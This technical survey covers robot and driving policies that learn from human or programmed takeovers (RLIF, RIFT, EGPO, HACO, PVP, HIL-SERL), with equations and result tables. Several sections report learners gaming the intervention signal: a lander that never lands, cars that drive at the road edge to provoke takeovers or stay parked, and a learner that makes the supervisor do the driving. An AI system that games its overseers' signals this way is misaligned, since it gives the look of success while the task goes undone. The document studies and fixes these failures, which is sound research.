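| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

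When takeovers depended on value, RLIF nearly matched the good supervisors and far exceeded the poor ones. HG-DAgger did worse in every row, and its scores fell sharply as the supervisors got worse, but its takeovers depended on how far the learner's action was from the supervisor's, not on value. When the best walker supervisor instead took over at random for about 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF, which suggests that copying can do well when an excellent supervisor controls most of the steps.

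The hopper scored 108 under a supervisor that scored 15, but the learner had other help. The supervisor judged actions with a critic of expert quality, and the replay buffer started with between 10 and 50 expert demonstrations. Neither would have been enough for ordinary cloning to do as well. It scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. The critic's quality mattered a great deal. With the weakest walker supervisor, the score fell from 103 to 67 when the critic was trained on data from a 60% policy, and to 34 when the data came from a 10% policy.

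With random takeovers on the walker, RLIF's scores roughly match the supervisors' own. A likely reason is that RLIF only ever penalises the learner's actions. Even when the timing of takeovers carries no information, the critic can still learn that the supervisor's actions go unpenalised, so RLIF imitates the supervisor indirectly. This can't be the full explanation, because the other tasks show a different pattern. On the hopper, RLIF still reached 75 with the weakest supervisor, perhaps because of the expert demonstrations in the buffer, while on the pen it did badly even with the strongest one. Some of the scores also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 50 for the middle walker supervisor.

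### A peg and a piece of cloth

In a test with a human supervisor, Luo and colleagues had a robot arm use two wrist cameras to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. In another task, the arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. A method that needs no task reward suits this task because it's hard to write a program that scores how well a cloth is unfolded. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and returned it by letting go.

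Each task began with five suboptimal demonstrations. The policy inserted the peg in all 20 test trials after six rounds and unfolded the cloth in 95% of trials after seven. With only 20 trials, the true success rate for peg insertion could still be about 86%, which would also be good for such a precise task. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so even a penalty at the last step kept 61% of its size when discounted back to the first.

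The operator took over whenever the policy seemed to be performing suboptimally. A supervisor who stepped in only to prevent damage would have let the arm wait safely above the hole, but this operator would presumably have taken over eventually, so the only reliable way to avoid takeovers was to insert the peg.

### The lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe such a supervisor for a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently. The supervisor's only intervention is an emergency stop when the craft is near the ground and descending too fast. A learner trained only to avoid takeovers stayed away from the ground, so it triggered no emergency stops but never landed. A self-driving car could likewise avoid takeovers by staying parked.

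The argument behind the example is general. Every policy $\pi$ has a visitation distribution, which describes how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr[s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi].$$

With finitely many states and actions, we can treat each distribution as a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The points that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor takes over after action $a$ in state $s$, a policy's discounted takeover frequency is

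$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This is linear in $d$, so minimising it is like finding the lowest points of a solid resting on a table. The solid may touch the table at a corner, along an edge or with a whole side, each of which is called a face. All policies on the lowest face trigger equally few takeovers, so the takeover reward doesn't favour any of them over the others.

The size of the face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over whenever the learner departs from the single best action, the face is one point, and avoiding takeovers means behaving optimally. If they react only to one bad action in one state, the face contains nearly every way of avoiding that action, and most of those are useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative takeovers are by

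$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\langle d-d',\,r^*\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the lowest face and $r^*$ the true reward. This is the difference in task performance between the best and the worst policy on the face. A small difference means that takeovers are informative, because any policy that avoids them is nearly as good as the best one that does. For the lander the difference is large, since both landing softly and never landing are on the face. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so the geometry is an idealisation, but a network that can both hover and land has the same problem.

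This is consistent with the bound of Luo and colleagues, which assumes that the supervisor reacts to any action that is worse by more than $\delta$, in any state. If $\delta$ is small enough, hovering would trigger takeovers. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study might well have stopped a hovering lander too, since it makes no progress. The objection is strongest when the supervisor's only job is to prevent harm, as a safety driver's usually is.

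*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence with human timing. Human operators decided when to take over from a simulated arm that was learning to open a cabinet, and a trained program supplied the corrections. The study compared RLIF's original reward with a version that added 10 for success and a penalty for safety violations. Performance was similar for about 3,000 steps, then deteriorated rapidly under the original reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that the arm was learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to guide it towards the goal. This matches the failure expected from the geometry, but the study tested only one task, and operators could take over at most five times in each 50-step episode, so some bad behaviour may have gone unpenalised.

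### Choosing among policies that avoid takeovers

If the reward doesn't determine which policy on the face training ends at, another part of the algorithm will. RLIF's underlying algorithm adds an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for varying its actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight $\omega$ of this bonus shrinks to zero, the result is the same as restricting the learner to takeover-free behaviour and then maximising entropy with a task reward of zero, so the policy ends up as random as it can be without triggering a takeover.

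Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the prior policy $\pi_0$, which the robot had before it learned from takeovers. RIFT maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. The main theorem assumes that some policy avoids takeovers completely. Under this assumption, as $\omega$ shrinks to zero, RIFT's solution becomes the one that entropy-regularised reinforcement learning would find within takeover-free behaviour if the reward for each action were $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$. This reward is close to zero for actions that the prior policy would almost certainly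 take and very negative for those it would almost never take, so the prior guides the choice among behaviours that avoid takeovers.

A task with a single step makes the difference concrete. Say the prior lands 60% of the time, hovers 30% and crashes 10%, and only crashing triggers a takeover. The two objectives then have exact solutions:

$$\pi_{\text{entropy}}(a)\propto e^{-\phi(a)/\omega},\qquad \pi_{\text{RIFT}}(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

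| Weight $\omega$ | Entropy bonus: land / hover / crash | RIFT: land / hover / crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% / 42% / 16% | 64% / 32% / 4% |
| 0.5 | 47% / 47% / 6% | 66% / 33% / 1% |
| Towards 0 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 67% / 33% / 0% |

In the limit, both methods eliminate crashes. But the entropy bonus makes landing less common than it was before training, because it pushes landing and hovering towards equal probability. RIFT keeps landing twice as likely as hovering, as in the prior, so eliminating the 10% of crashes raises landing from 60% to 67%. The gain is modest because the takeovers provide no evidence that landing is better than hovering.

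With $\omega=1$, the entropy bonus even makes crashes more frequent than under the prior. This can't happen with RIFT, because Pronovost and colleagues prove that for any positive $\omega$, the exact solution triggers no more takeovers than the prior policy, and fewer unless the prior already triggers as few as possible. They call this provable improvement, but it applies only to takeovers and doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task more often.

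The same reasoning extends to longer tasks. If actions have predictable effects and there's no discounting, RIFT's limit is the prior's behaviour without the runs that would trigger a takeover. This works well if most of the prior's safe runs are successful. In a longer task, an entropy bonus can do worse than an even split. With a finite set of actions, the bonus is never negative, so a lander can keep collecting it while it stays in the air, whereas landing ends the episode.

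### RIFT with emergency stops

In practice, RIFT uses the same kind of reward as RLIF. Each run ends when the supervisor presses the stop, and the action that triggered it gets a reward of −1. The new policy starts as a copy of the prior. Training uses residual Q-learning, an existing method that adapts a policy to an added reward without knowing the reward behind the original policy. This is convenient when the prior comes from behavioural cloning, which has no explicit reward.

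Whether the software treats a takeover as the end of a run affects what the policy learns. On the Twizy, a takeover removed the future term from the critic's target. Pronovost and colleagues keep that term, so their target after a takeover is $-1+\gamma V(s')$ rather than −1. When they instead marked emergency stops as true endings, the policy learned to avoid the stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. The cut-off itself acted as a strong penalty and outweighed the influence of the prior.

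They tested RIFT on the lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. Trained programs acted as supervisors, stopping the learner when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. RIFT consistently outperformed takeover avoidance alone, and its advantage was largest with a good prior and a tolerant supervisor. On Half Cheetah, the policy trained without the prior bounced up and down while moving slowly forward, whereas RIFT's policy ran faster and more efficiently.

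They also delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps after the error. These are the success rates on the lander:

| Delay in steps | Takeover avoidance alone | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

For delays of up to 20 steps, the left-hand figures are uncertain by about 16 to 27 percentage points, but the drop at 32 steps is clear. A penalty keeps 72% of its size over 32 steps, so discounting doesn't explain the drop. Pronovost and colleagues think delay makes it harder to identify the action at fault. RIFT's figures are final success rates, not gains over the prior, so some of the 99% may reflect what the prior could already do.

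A fixed number of steps also doesn't capture how human delays vary. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs even when the supervisor overlooked 90% of the steps that should have triggered a stop, compared with 45% without the prior. False alarms did more harm than missed takeovers, because each one ends the run and the learner gets no data about what would have come next. When about 80% of otherwise good runs contained a false alarm, RIFT still succeeded 92% of the time and takeover avoidance alone 47%. When 99% of those runs contained one, both methods succeeded about 60% of the time.

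Other tests used simple physical rules, like the one about descending too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land under these rules, while a learner trained only to avoid takeovers stayed away from the ground. Under a rule about horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were mostly crashes into the ground, which that rule didn't penalise. Pronovost and colleagues then made the descent rule so strict that the expert's own landings would have broken it. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior had, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. So a learner pulled towards the prior can still learn behaviour that the prior didn't show.

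The experiments had no human supervisors, because Pronovost and colleagues wanted precise control over when takeovers happened. The "RLIF" in their comparison is RIFT's algorithm with $\omega$ set to zero, trained on emergency stops. Luo and colleagues' version also learned from recoveries and started with demonstrations in its buffer, which could have drawn it towards the task. The comparison is strong evidence that avoiding takeovers is an incomplete objective, but weaker evidence about how RIFT would compare with the full RLIF system on a real robot.

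### What the prior has to supply

RIFT needs a prior that is safe and also gives useful actions more probability than useless ones among those the supervisor allows. If the prior in the one-step example had put 30% on landing and 60% on hovering, RIFT would end at 33% landing and 67% hovering, which is worse than the even split from the entropy bonus. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing one point on the face is right for every task, because whenever the face contains at least two points, some reward makes the chosen one suboptimal.

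They also built a prior that should make RIFT fail, training it only to avoid takeovers so that it contained no information the takeovers didn't already provide. It landed in nearly half of its runs, and further training with RIFT hardly changed that, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a prior is good. A prior that lands half the time because it has learned from landings can improve, since its preferences still favour landing once the takeovers have removed its mistakes.

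The prior must also give every action some probability. If it gives landing zero probability, $\log\pi_0$ for landing is minus infinity, and no amount of takeover data will make RIFT land. Cloned policies can come close to this when the demonstrations leave out a manoeuvre. A small probability matters less if the takeovers rule out all the alternatives.

It was also difficult to get usable probabilities out of a neural network. With the standard action distribution for this kind of algorithm, performance could collapse even without a takeover penalty. Pronovost and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve of fixed width around the prior's main action. With $\omega=0.001$, the value used on the lander, this amounts to a penalty of 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. The change made training much more stable, but it keeps only the prior's main action and discards the prior's confidence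 in it. The experiments therefore used less information than the theorem allows for. Values of $\omega$ across one or two orders of magnitude gave near-optimal results, and the best value was smaller when takeovers were more informative.

If the software can detect success, the prior doesn't have to supply all the information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues note that extra rewards fit directly into their objective. Zhang and colleagues added one such reward to RLIF, 10 points for success.

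## Learning values from takeovers in driving

A learner that only avoids takeovers has no goal to work towards, so one line of driving research also teaches the critic that the supervisor's own actions are good. Most of this work comes from Bolei Zhou's group, and most of the experiments use MetaDrive, a simulator that can generate an unlimited number of road layouts. The learner trains on one set of roads and is tested on another, among traffic, cones and broken-down cars. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination.

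### A trained policy as the instructor

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, started with a program as the supervisor. They trained a driving policy $\mathcal{E}$ at length by reinforcement learning and then had it watch over a new learner. It takes over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the learner's action $a$ itself, that is, when

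$$\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)<\eta$$

for some threshold $\eta$. This worked better than a fixed rule based on the distance to other cars and to the road edge, which cut the learner's test success from 0.85 to 0.57.

The method, EGPO, still uses the simulator's reward, which pays for progress along the route and adds a bonus at the destination. This opens a loophole. The reward keeps coming while the supervisor drives, and this supervisor reached the destination in 86% of its own test runs. A learner that forces the supervisor to do all the driving therefore collects about as much reward as one that drives well. To close the loophole, EGPO limits the takeovers:

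$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\leq C,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 when the supervisor is in control and 0 otherwise, and $C$ was 20. In practice the software charges the learner a price for each supervised step. The price rises while the learner is over the limit and falls when it is under. Simple price updates swung back and forth and made training unstable, so Peng and his co-authors used a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its trend. Without the controller, success was 0.67.

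EGPO's success rate averaged 0.85 over five training runs, almost the same as its supervisor's. DAgger reached 0.66 and behavioural cloning 0.57. The most important result for later work was that EGPO's success rate fell only to 0.79 when the simulator's reward was set to zero. The supervisor's actions and the timing of its takeovers could therefore replace most of what the reward had provided.

In a small trial with a human supervisor on a single map, the learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, whereas a conventional algorithm needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of human driving never finished the route.

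### HACO: three terms instead of a reward

HACO, the method of Li and colleagues, makes the human supervisor standard and drops the reward. While the person drives, the software keeps asking the learner what it would have done, so every step of a takeover yields a pair of actions: the human's $a_h$ and the learner's $a_n$. HACO trains a "proxy value" $Q$ to rank the first above the second by minimising

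$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr]$$

over the steps under human control. This says which action is better, but not by how much.

Most steps have no such pair. For these, HACO relies on temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each action towards the discounted value of what comes next. The target is the usual one for a critic, with the reward left out and an entropy term added:

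$$Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s_{t+1})\bigr].$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the action the car carried out, whether the human or the policy chose it. The term $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta$ adds value to states in which the policy still varies its actions. Li and colleagues included it to make the learner explore widely among the states the human permits. If the learner rarely reached states with high proxy values, those values would seldom spread to earlier steps.

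The third term is a separate cost for takeovers. It depends on the angle between the two actions, treated as arrows:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

An action in MetaDrive has two components, steering and acceleration. If the human brakes in a straight line while the learner accelerates, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2, the maximum. If the learner only steers, the cost is 1. If both brake, it is 0. This form reduces the penalty for late takeovers, because a learner that is already correcting its mistake acts much like the human. But the cosine ignores the size of the actions, so the cost is 0 even when the learner barely brakes and the human brakes as hard as possible.

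A second critic, $Q^{\text{int}}$, adds up the expected future takeover costs, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\bigr].$$

### Learners that provoke takeovers

The separate cost is useful even though the proxy value already ranks the learner's rejected action below the human's, because that value describes the learner and the human driving together. Suppose the car drifts to the edge of the road and the human steers it back. Training raises the value of the human's steering at the edge, and temporal-difference learning can pass some of that value back to the actions that took the car there. Uneventful driving in the middle of the road gets no such increase, because nobody takes over. Heading for the edge can therefore have a higher value than staying in the middle. The human corrects this every time in training, but in the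 test nobody takes over and the car leaves the road.

Both EGPO and HACO showed this failure when the experimenters removed the part that discourages takeovers.

| Version | Supervisor | Training runs | Test success | What the car learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | program | 5 | 0.85 | to reach the destination |
| EGPO, no limit on takeovers | program | 5 | 0.00 | to drive at the road boundary |
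| HACO | human | 3 | 0.83 | to reach the destination |
| HACO, no takeover cost | human | 1 | 0.00 | to drive at the road boundary |
| HACO, constant takeover cost | human | 1 | 0.00 | to stay at its starting point |

Li and colleagues ran each of their two ablations only once because human time was limited. The single run matters little for the ablation that removed the takeover cost, since EGPO without that cost failed in the same way in all five runs. In EGPO the incentive came from the simulator's reward, which suggests that the problem doesn't depend on how a method defines value. It can arise whenever a learner gets credit for what happens after a takeover.

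With a constant cost of 1 for every takeover, however similar the two actions were, the learner avoided takeovers by going nowhere. (It still averaged 0.42 collisions per test run, presumably because other traffic hit it.) Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay in human reactions. That may be right, but the constant cost is also larger than the cosine cost in many cases. When the two actions differ by 30 degrees, the cosine cost is about 0.13, so the constant is more than seven times as high. One run with one value can't rule out that a smaller constant would have worked.

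### How well HACO drove

On MetaDrive's test roads, HACO succeeded 83% of the time after 30,000 training steps, or about 50 minutes. IWR, which copies recoveries with extra weight, succeeded 64% of the time, and HG-DAgger, which copies them without the extra weight, succeeded only 4% of the time. Both copying methods had more data than HACO. They started with 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 hadn't been enough to teach basic skills, and then collected 20,000 more with a supervisor. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, given the simulator's reward and a penalty for crashes, succeeded 82% of the time, but it needed a million steps and had far more crashes during training.

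The gap between IWR and HG-DAgger is further evidence that recoveries need extra weight. The size of HACO's lead over IWR is less certain, because each imitation method had one run with one supervisor, and a second person might have produced quite different data.

Li and colleagues also tried HACO in CARLA, a more realistic simulator, where the learner saw a top-down picture of the road. They trained it in one virtual town and tested it in another. HACO succeeded in 35% of runs after 8,000 training steps, and PPO, a standard algorithm, had the same success rate after 500,000. HACO needed much less practice, but it still failed in about two-thirds of runs, which is too often for real driving.

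HACO's cars are also too cautious, as Li and colleagues admit. A supervisor who rescues a car usually slows it down first, so the human actions with high values are mostly braking, and the learner drives slowly and keeps giving way at junctions. A takeover cost does little to correct this if the supervisor tolerates slow driving, as someone whose job is to prevent crashes probably will.

### Proxy Value Propagation

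The group's next method is simpler. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe PVP, which they first presented at a conference in 2023. Instead of only ranking the two actions, PVP gives them target values. During a takeover, the human's action should have the value +1 and the learner's −1. The loss is the squared distance from these labels, which expands to

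$$\begin{aligned}
&(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\\
&\quad=2\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr]+Q(s,a_h)^2+Q(s,a_n)^2+2.
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket is HACO's ranking term. On its own it has no minimum, because training can always lower it by pushing the two values further apart. The squares stop this, and the label loss is zero once the values reach +1 and −1.

Temporal-difference learning then spreads the labels to every other step, again without a reward. Without this spreading, test success on MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220 in a single run. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP didn't help, and the one run with it scored 0.755.

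PVP has no separate cost for takeovers, which is surprising after what happened to HACO. The −1 label partly replaces one by making the rejected action the worse choice at the moment of the takeover. But it doesn't obviously remove the incentive to reach situations where the human takes over. The best action at the road edge is the human's, with a value of 1, so the action that brings the car there can have nearly the same value. PVP may avoid this problem because people also drive normally. Participants were advised to keep full control for the first one or two episodes, so the +1 labels also cover ordinary driving along the route, and a learner can reach high values by following it.

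In a preliminary experiment, Peng and his co-authors used +1 and −1 as rewards instead, and the policy learned nothing, however often the human took over. A reward has to belong to an action that was carried out, because the critic's update depends on the state that came next. The learner's rejected action never reaches the car, so it can't receive the −1. Every step under human control earns +1, so the best strategy is to drive badly until the human takes over for good. RLIF avoids this by penalizing the learner's last action before the takeover, which the robot did carry out.

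Two practical choices also mattered. First, like IWR, PVP keeps human-controlled and learner-controlled steps in separate buffers and draws equally from each. Without this balance, people had to repeatedly demonstrate brief manoeuvres, such as pulling away at the start. Second, the learner's actions contain no random variation. Participants found a randomly varying car exhausting to supervise, since it could swerve towards the roadside without warning. In CARLA, PVP succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 33% without the balanced buffers and 20% with a randomised policy, though these two variants were each trained only once.

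The experimenters also asked five students to supervise the methods in random order and then rate each one from 1 to 5. A high score for stress means the person felt relaxed.

| Method | Did what I intended | Learned the task | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

HACO was clearly the most tiring, which fits the complaint about random actions. The difference in stress between PVP and IWR is negligible with five participants. The ratings of how well the car learned agree with its test results, but they aren't independent evidence, because participants had watched it improve or fail.

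PVP assumes that the human's action is always good, and Peng and his co-authors acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning. This could be a serious limitation outside driving, because in Teegavarapu and colleagues' robot-arm study the human's correction was often no better than the robot's own action.

### Fifteen minutes with a real robot

HACO and PVP were simulation studies. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took the approach to two real machines, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's labels and adds a cloning term to the policy's training:

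$$\min_\pi\;-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\bigl[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr].$$

The first part favours actions the critic rates highly. The second keeps the policy close to what the human did, which protects it when the critic gives high values to actions nobody has tried.

In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using colour and depth images, without hitting obstacles or people. In the other, each robot had to follow a walking person from about four metres away. For this task, the robots received the position and size of a box that a separate program had drawn around the person, instead of images. The robots started with no training and learned from 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervised operation. The whole process took less than 15 minutes.

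These are the success rates over 20 trials per test, compared with a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human control:

| Test | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: empty | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: person steps out suddenly | 60% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot: person stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |
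| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The sharp turn is the most striking result because nobody had demonstrated it. The person immediately walks off sideways, and the robot has to turn after them before they leave the camera's view. In ordinary demonstrations the operator rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloned policy had no examples of bringing them back into view. During PVP4Real's training the learner presumably lost them sometimes, and the operator showed it how to recover.

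That explanation would apply equally to HG-DAgger, which also collects recoveries where the learner goes wrong. The real-robot experiments compared PVP4Real only with cloning, so we can't tell from them how much the learned values contributed beyond the takeovers. In simulation, with a program as supervisor and eight runs per method, PVP4Real completed the task more often than EIL and HACO and needed less supervision than PVP.

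### Letting the learner ask for help

A proxy value can also determine when the learner requests help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) reversed PVP's labels in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. Their critic learns −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a threshold, so a high value means that an expert would probably object. The method, AIM, starts with a couple of episodes in which the expert watches and takes over as usual. Then the learner acts alone and requests help when the value of its next action is in the top 5% of the values for its own stored states. The expert stays in control until their actions agree closely enough. The policy learns by copying the expert, as in HG-DAgger.

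After 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM reached 82% success on MetaDrive, compared with 62% for PVP, 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in novel or risky states. Temporal-difference learning mattered here too, because it lets the critic predict mistakes a few steps ahead, and success was 57% without it.

The comparison of AIM with PVP and HG-DAgger depends on what counts as involvement. PVP and HG-DAgger need someone to watch all the time, so every step counted, and training stopped after 2,000. For AIM, almost the only steps that counted were those on which it asked for help, so it could practise for 7,700 steps in total. That is a fair way to count in a simulator, where an unwatched crash does no harm, but in a real car somebody would have to watch the other 5,700 steps as well. The supervisor was a program that could always supply the right action, and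 Cai and his co-authors did no study with people.

### From values to preferences

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the forecasting method of Cai and colleagues described earlier, does not use a value function. It trains the policy to prefer the human's action in the forecast states, which spreads the effect of a takeover forwards in time, whereas PVP spreads it backwards through the critic. PPL therefore does not need to learn a critic from a few thousand steps.

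The software also draws the forecast on the screen as the learner's predicted path for the next second, in red if it leads to a collision, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess what the car is about to do. Forecasting with a simple model of the car's movement that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well as using the full simulator, with 78% success instead of 81%.

Those two figures and the ablation results come from tests with a program as supervisor. PPL trains the policy with two losses, one for the preferences and one for copying the human's actions. Copying alone gave 42% success and preferences alone 4%. A preference loss only trains the policy to make one action more probable than another, and without some copying the policy seems able to choose actions far from anything a person would do. Replacing the learner's rejected action with a random one reduced success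 to 38%, so it helps that PPL pushes the policy away from the particular mistake it was making.

With human supervisors, PPL reached 76% after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. The table sets this beside the earlier MetaDrive results with people.

| | HACO study | PVP study | PPL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control device | steering wheel | keyboard | gamepad |
| Training steps | 30,000–50,000 | 40,000–51,000 | 10,000 |
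| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | – |
| EIL | – | – | 1% |
| IWR | 64% | 47% | 23% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| PVP | – | 86% | 46% |
| PPL | – | – | 76% |

PPL learns faster than PVP, but PVP did better with four times as many steps. Nobody has shown that PPL produces a better driver in the end.

HACO's results are more worrying. The same group, using the same simulator, measured 83% in one study and 14% in the next, although the second run was longer. A keyboard gives cruder control than a steering wheel, but PVP reached 86% with it. The 14% has no error margin, so it probably comes from a single run. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that HACO works only under fairly particular conditions. The newest method wins in every column, but its inventors ran the comparison. They know how to tune their own method and may not have spent as long on the others.

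The supervisor can matter as much as the algorithm. HG-DAgger scored 4 or 5% when people took over but 61% in the AIM study, where a program took over and training lasted only 2,000 steps. A program always follows the same policy, so it is much easier to copy than a person who, in the same situation, brakes hard one time and swerves the next. Results with simulated supervisors therefore tend to overstate how well methods that rely on copying work with people.

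Later work applied preference learning from takeovers to much larger driving models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, fine-tuned a camera-based policy that had already learned from recorded driving. A rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic runs alongside the policy. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's. TakeAD first trains the policy to imitate the program's actions, mixed with the old demonstrations, and then applies a preference loss that ranks the program's actions above what the policy would have done. After several rounds, TakeAD's driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of test scenarios in CARLA, was 12.5% higher than that of the best earlier method. Some of that gain may come from a second output that TakeAD added to the model, which controls the pedals and steering directly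 for quicker reactions. The program may also have taken over at times in response to things the cameras couldn't see.

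## Takeovers in reinforcement learning for robot manipulation

Success is often easier to detect in manipulation than in driving. For example, a camera image usually shows whether a memory card is in its slot. A robot arm can therefore learn from a task reward and from takeovers at the same time, so a policy can't score well just by avoiding takeovers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which much of the later work uses as its baseline.

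### HIL-SERL step by step

Training a policy for a new task takes four steps:

1. The operator steers the robot through the task and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. The software uses these to train a classifier that recognises success in camera images. It is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator can record extra examples of whatever it gets wrong.
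2. The operator gives 20 to 30 full demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The policy starts to act, and the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse. A step earns a reward of 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.
4. Meanwhile, a second process trains the critic and the policy and regularly sends the updated policy to the robot. This continues until the policy stops improving.

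The learner's own steps go into an ordinary replay buffer. Takeover steps go into both this buffer and the demonstration buffer, and every training batch draws half of its steps from each. Human actions therefore influence training more than their number would suggest. For example, if the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 2,000 takeover steps, and the replay buffer holds 32,000 steps (the total for inserting a memory card), training draws each takeover step nine times as often as each of the learner's steps.

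This resembles IWR's reweighting, but HIL-SERL doesn't train the policy to copy anything. It uses RLPD, as RLIF did, and human actions affect the policy only through the critic. If a correction was clumsy and the critic assigns a higher value to another action, the policy can take that action instead.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to step in often at first and less as the policy improves, making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. They warn against persistently taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable. Their own operators did use long takeovers while the policy was immature, so the problem seems to be continuing to use them after that.

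### HIL-SERL against HG-DAgger

In the main comparison, HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers per episode. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task in the table.

| Task | Training, hours | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger, seconds per run | HIL-SERL, seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
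| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part, two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object, two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
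| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

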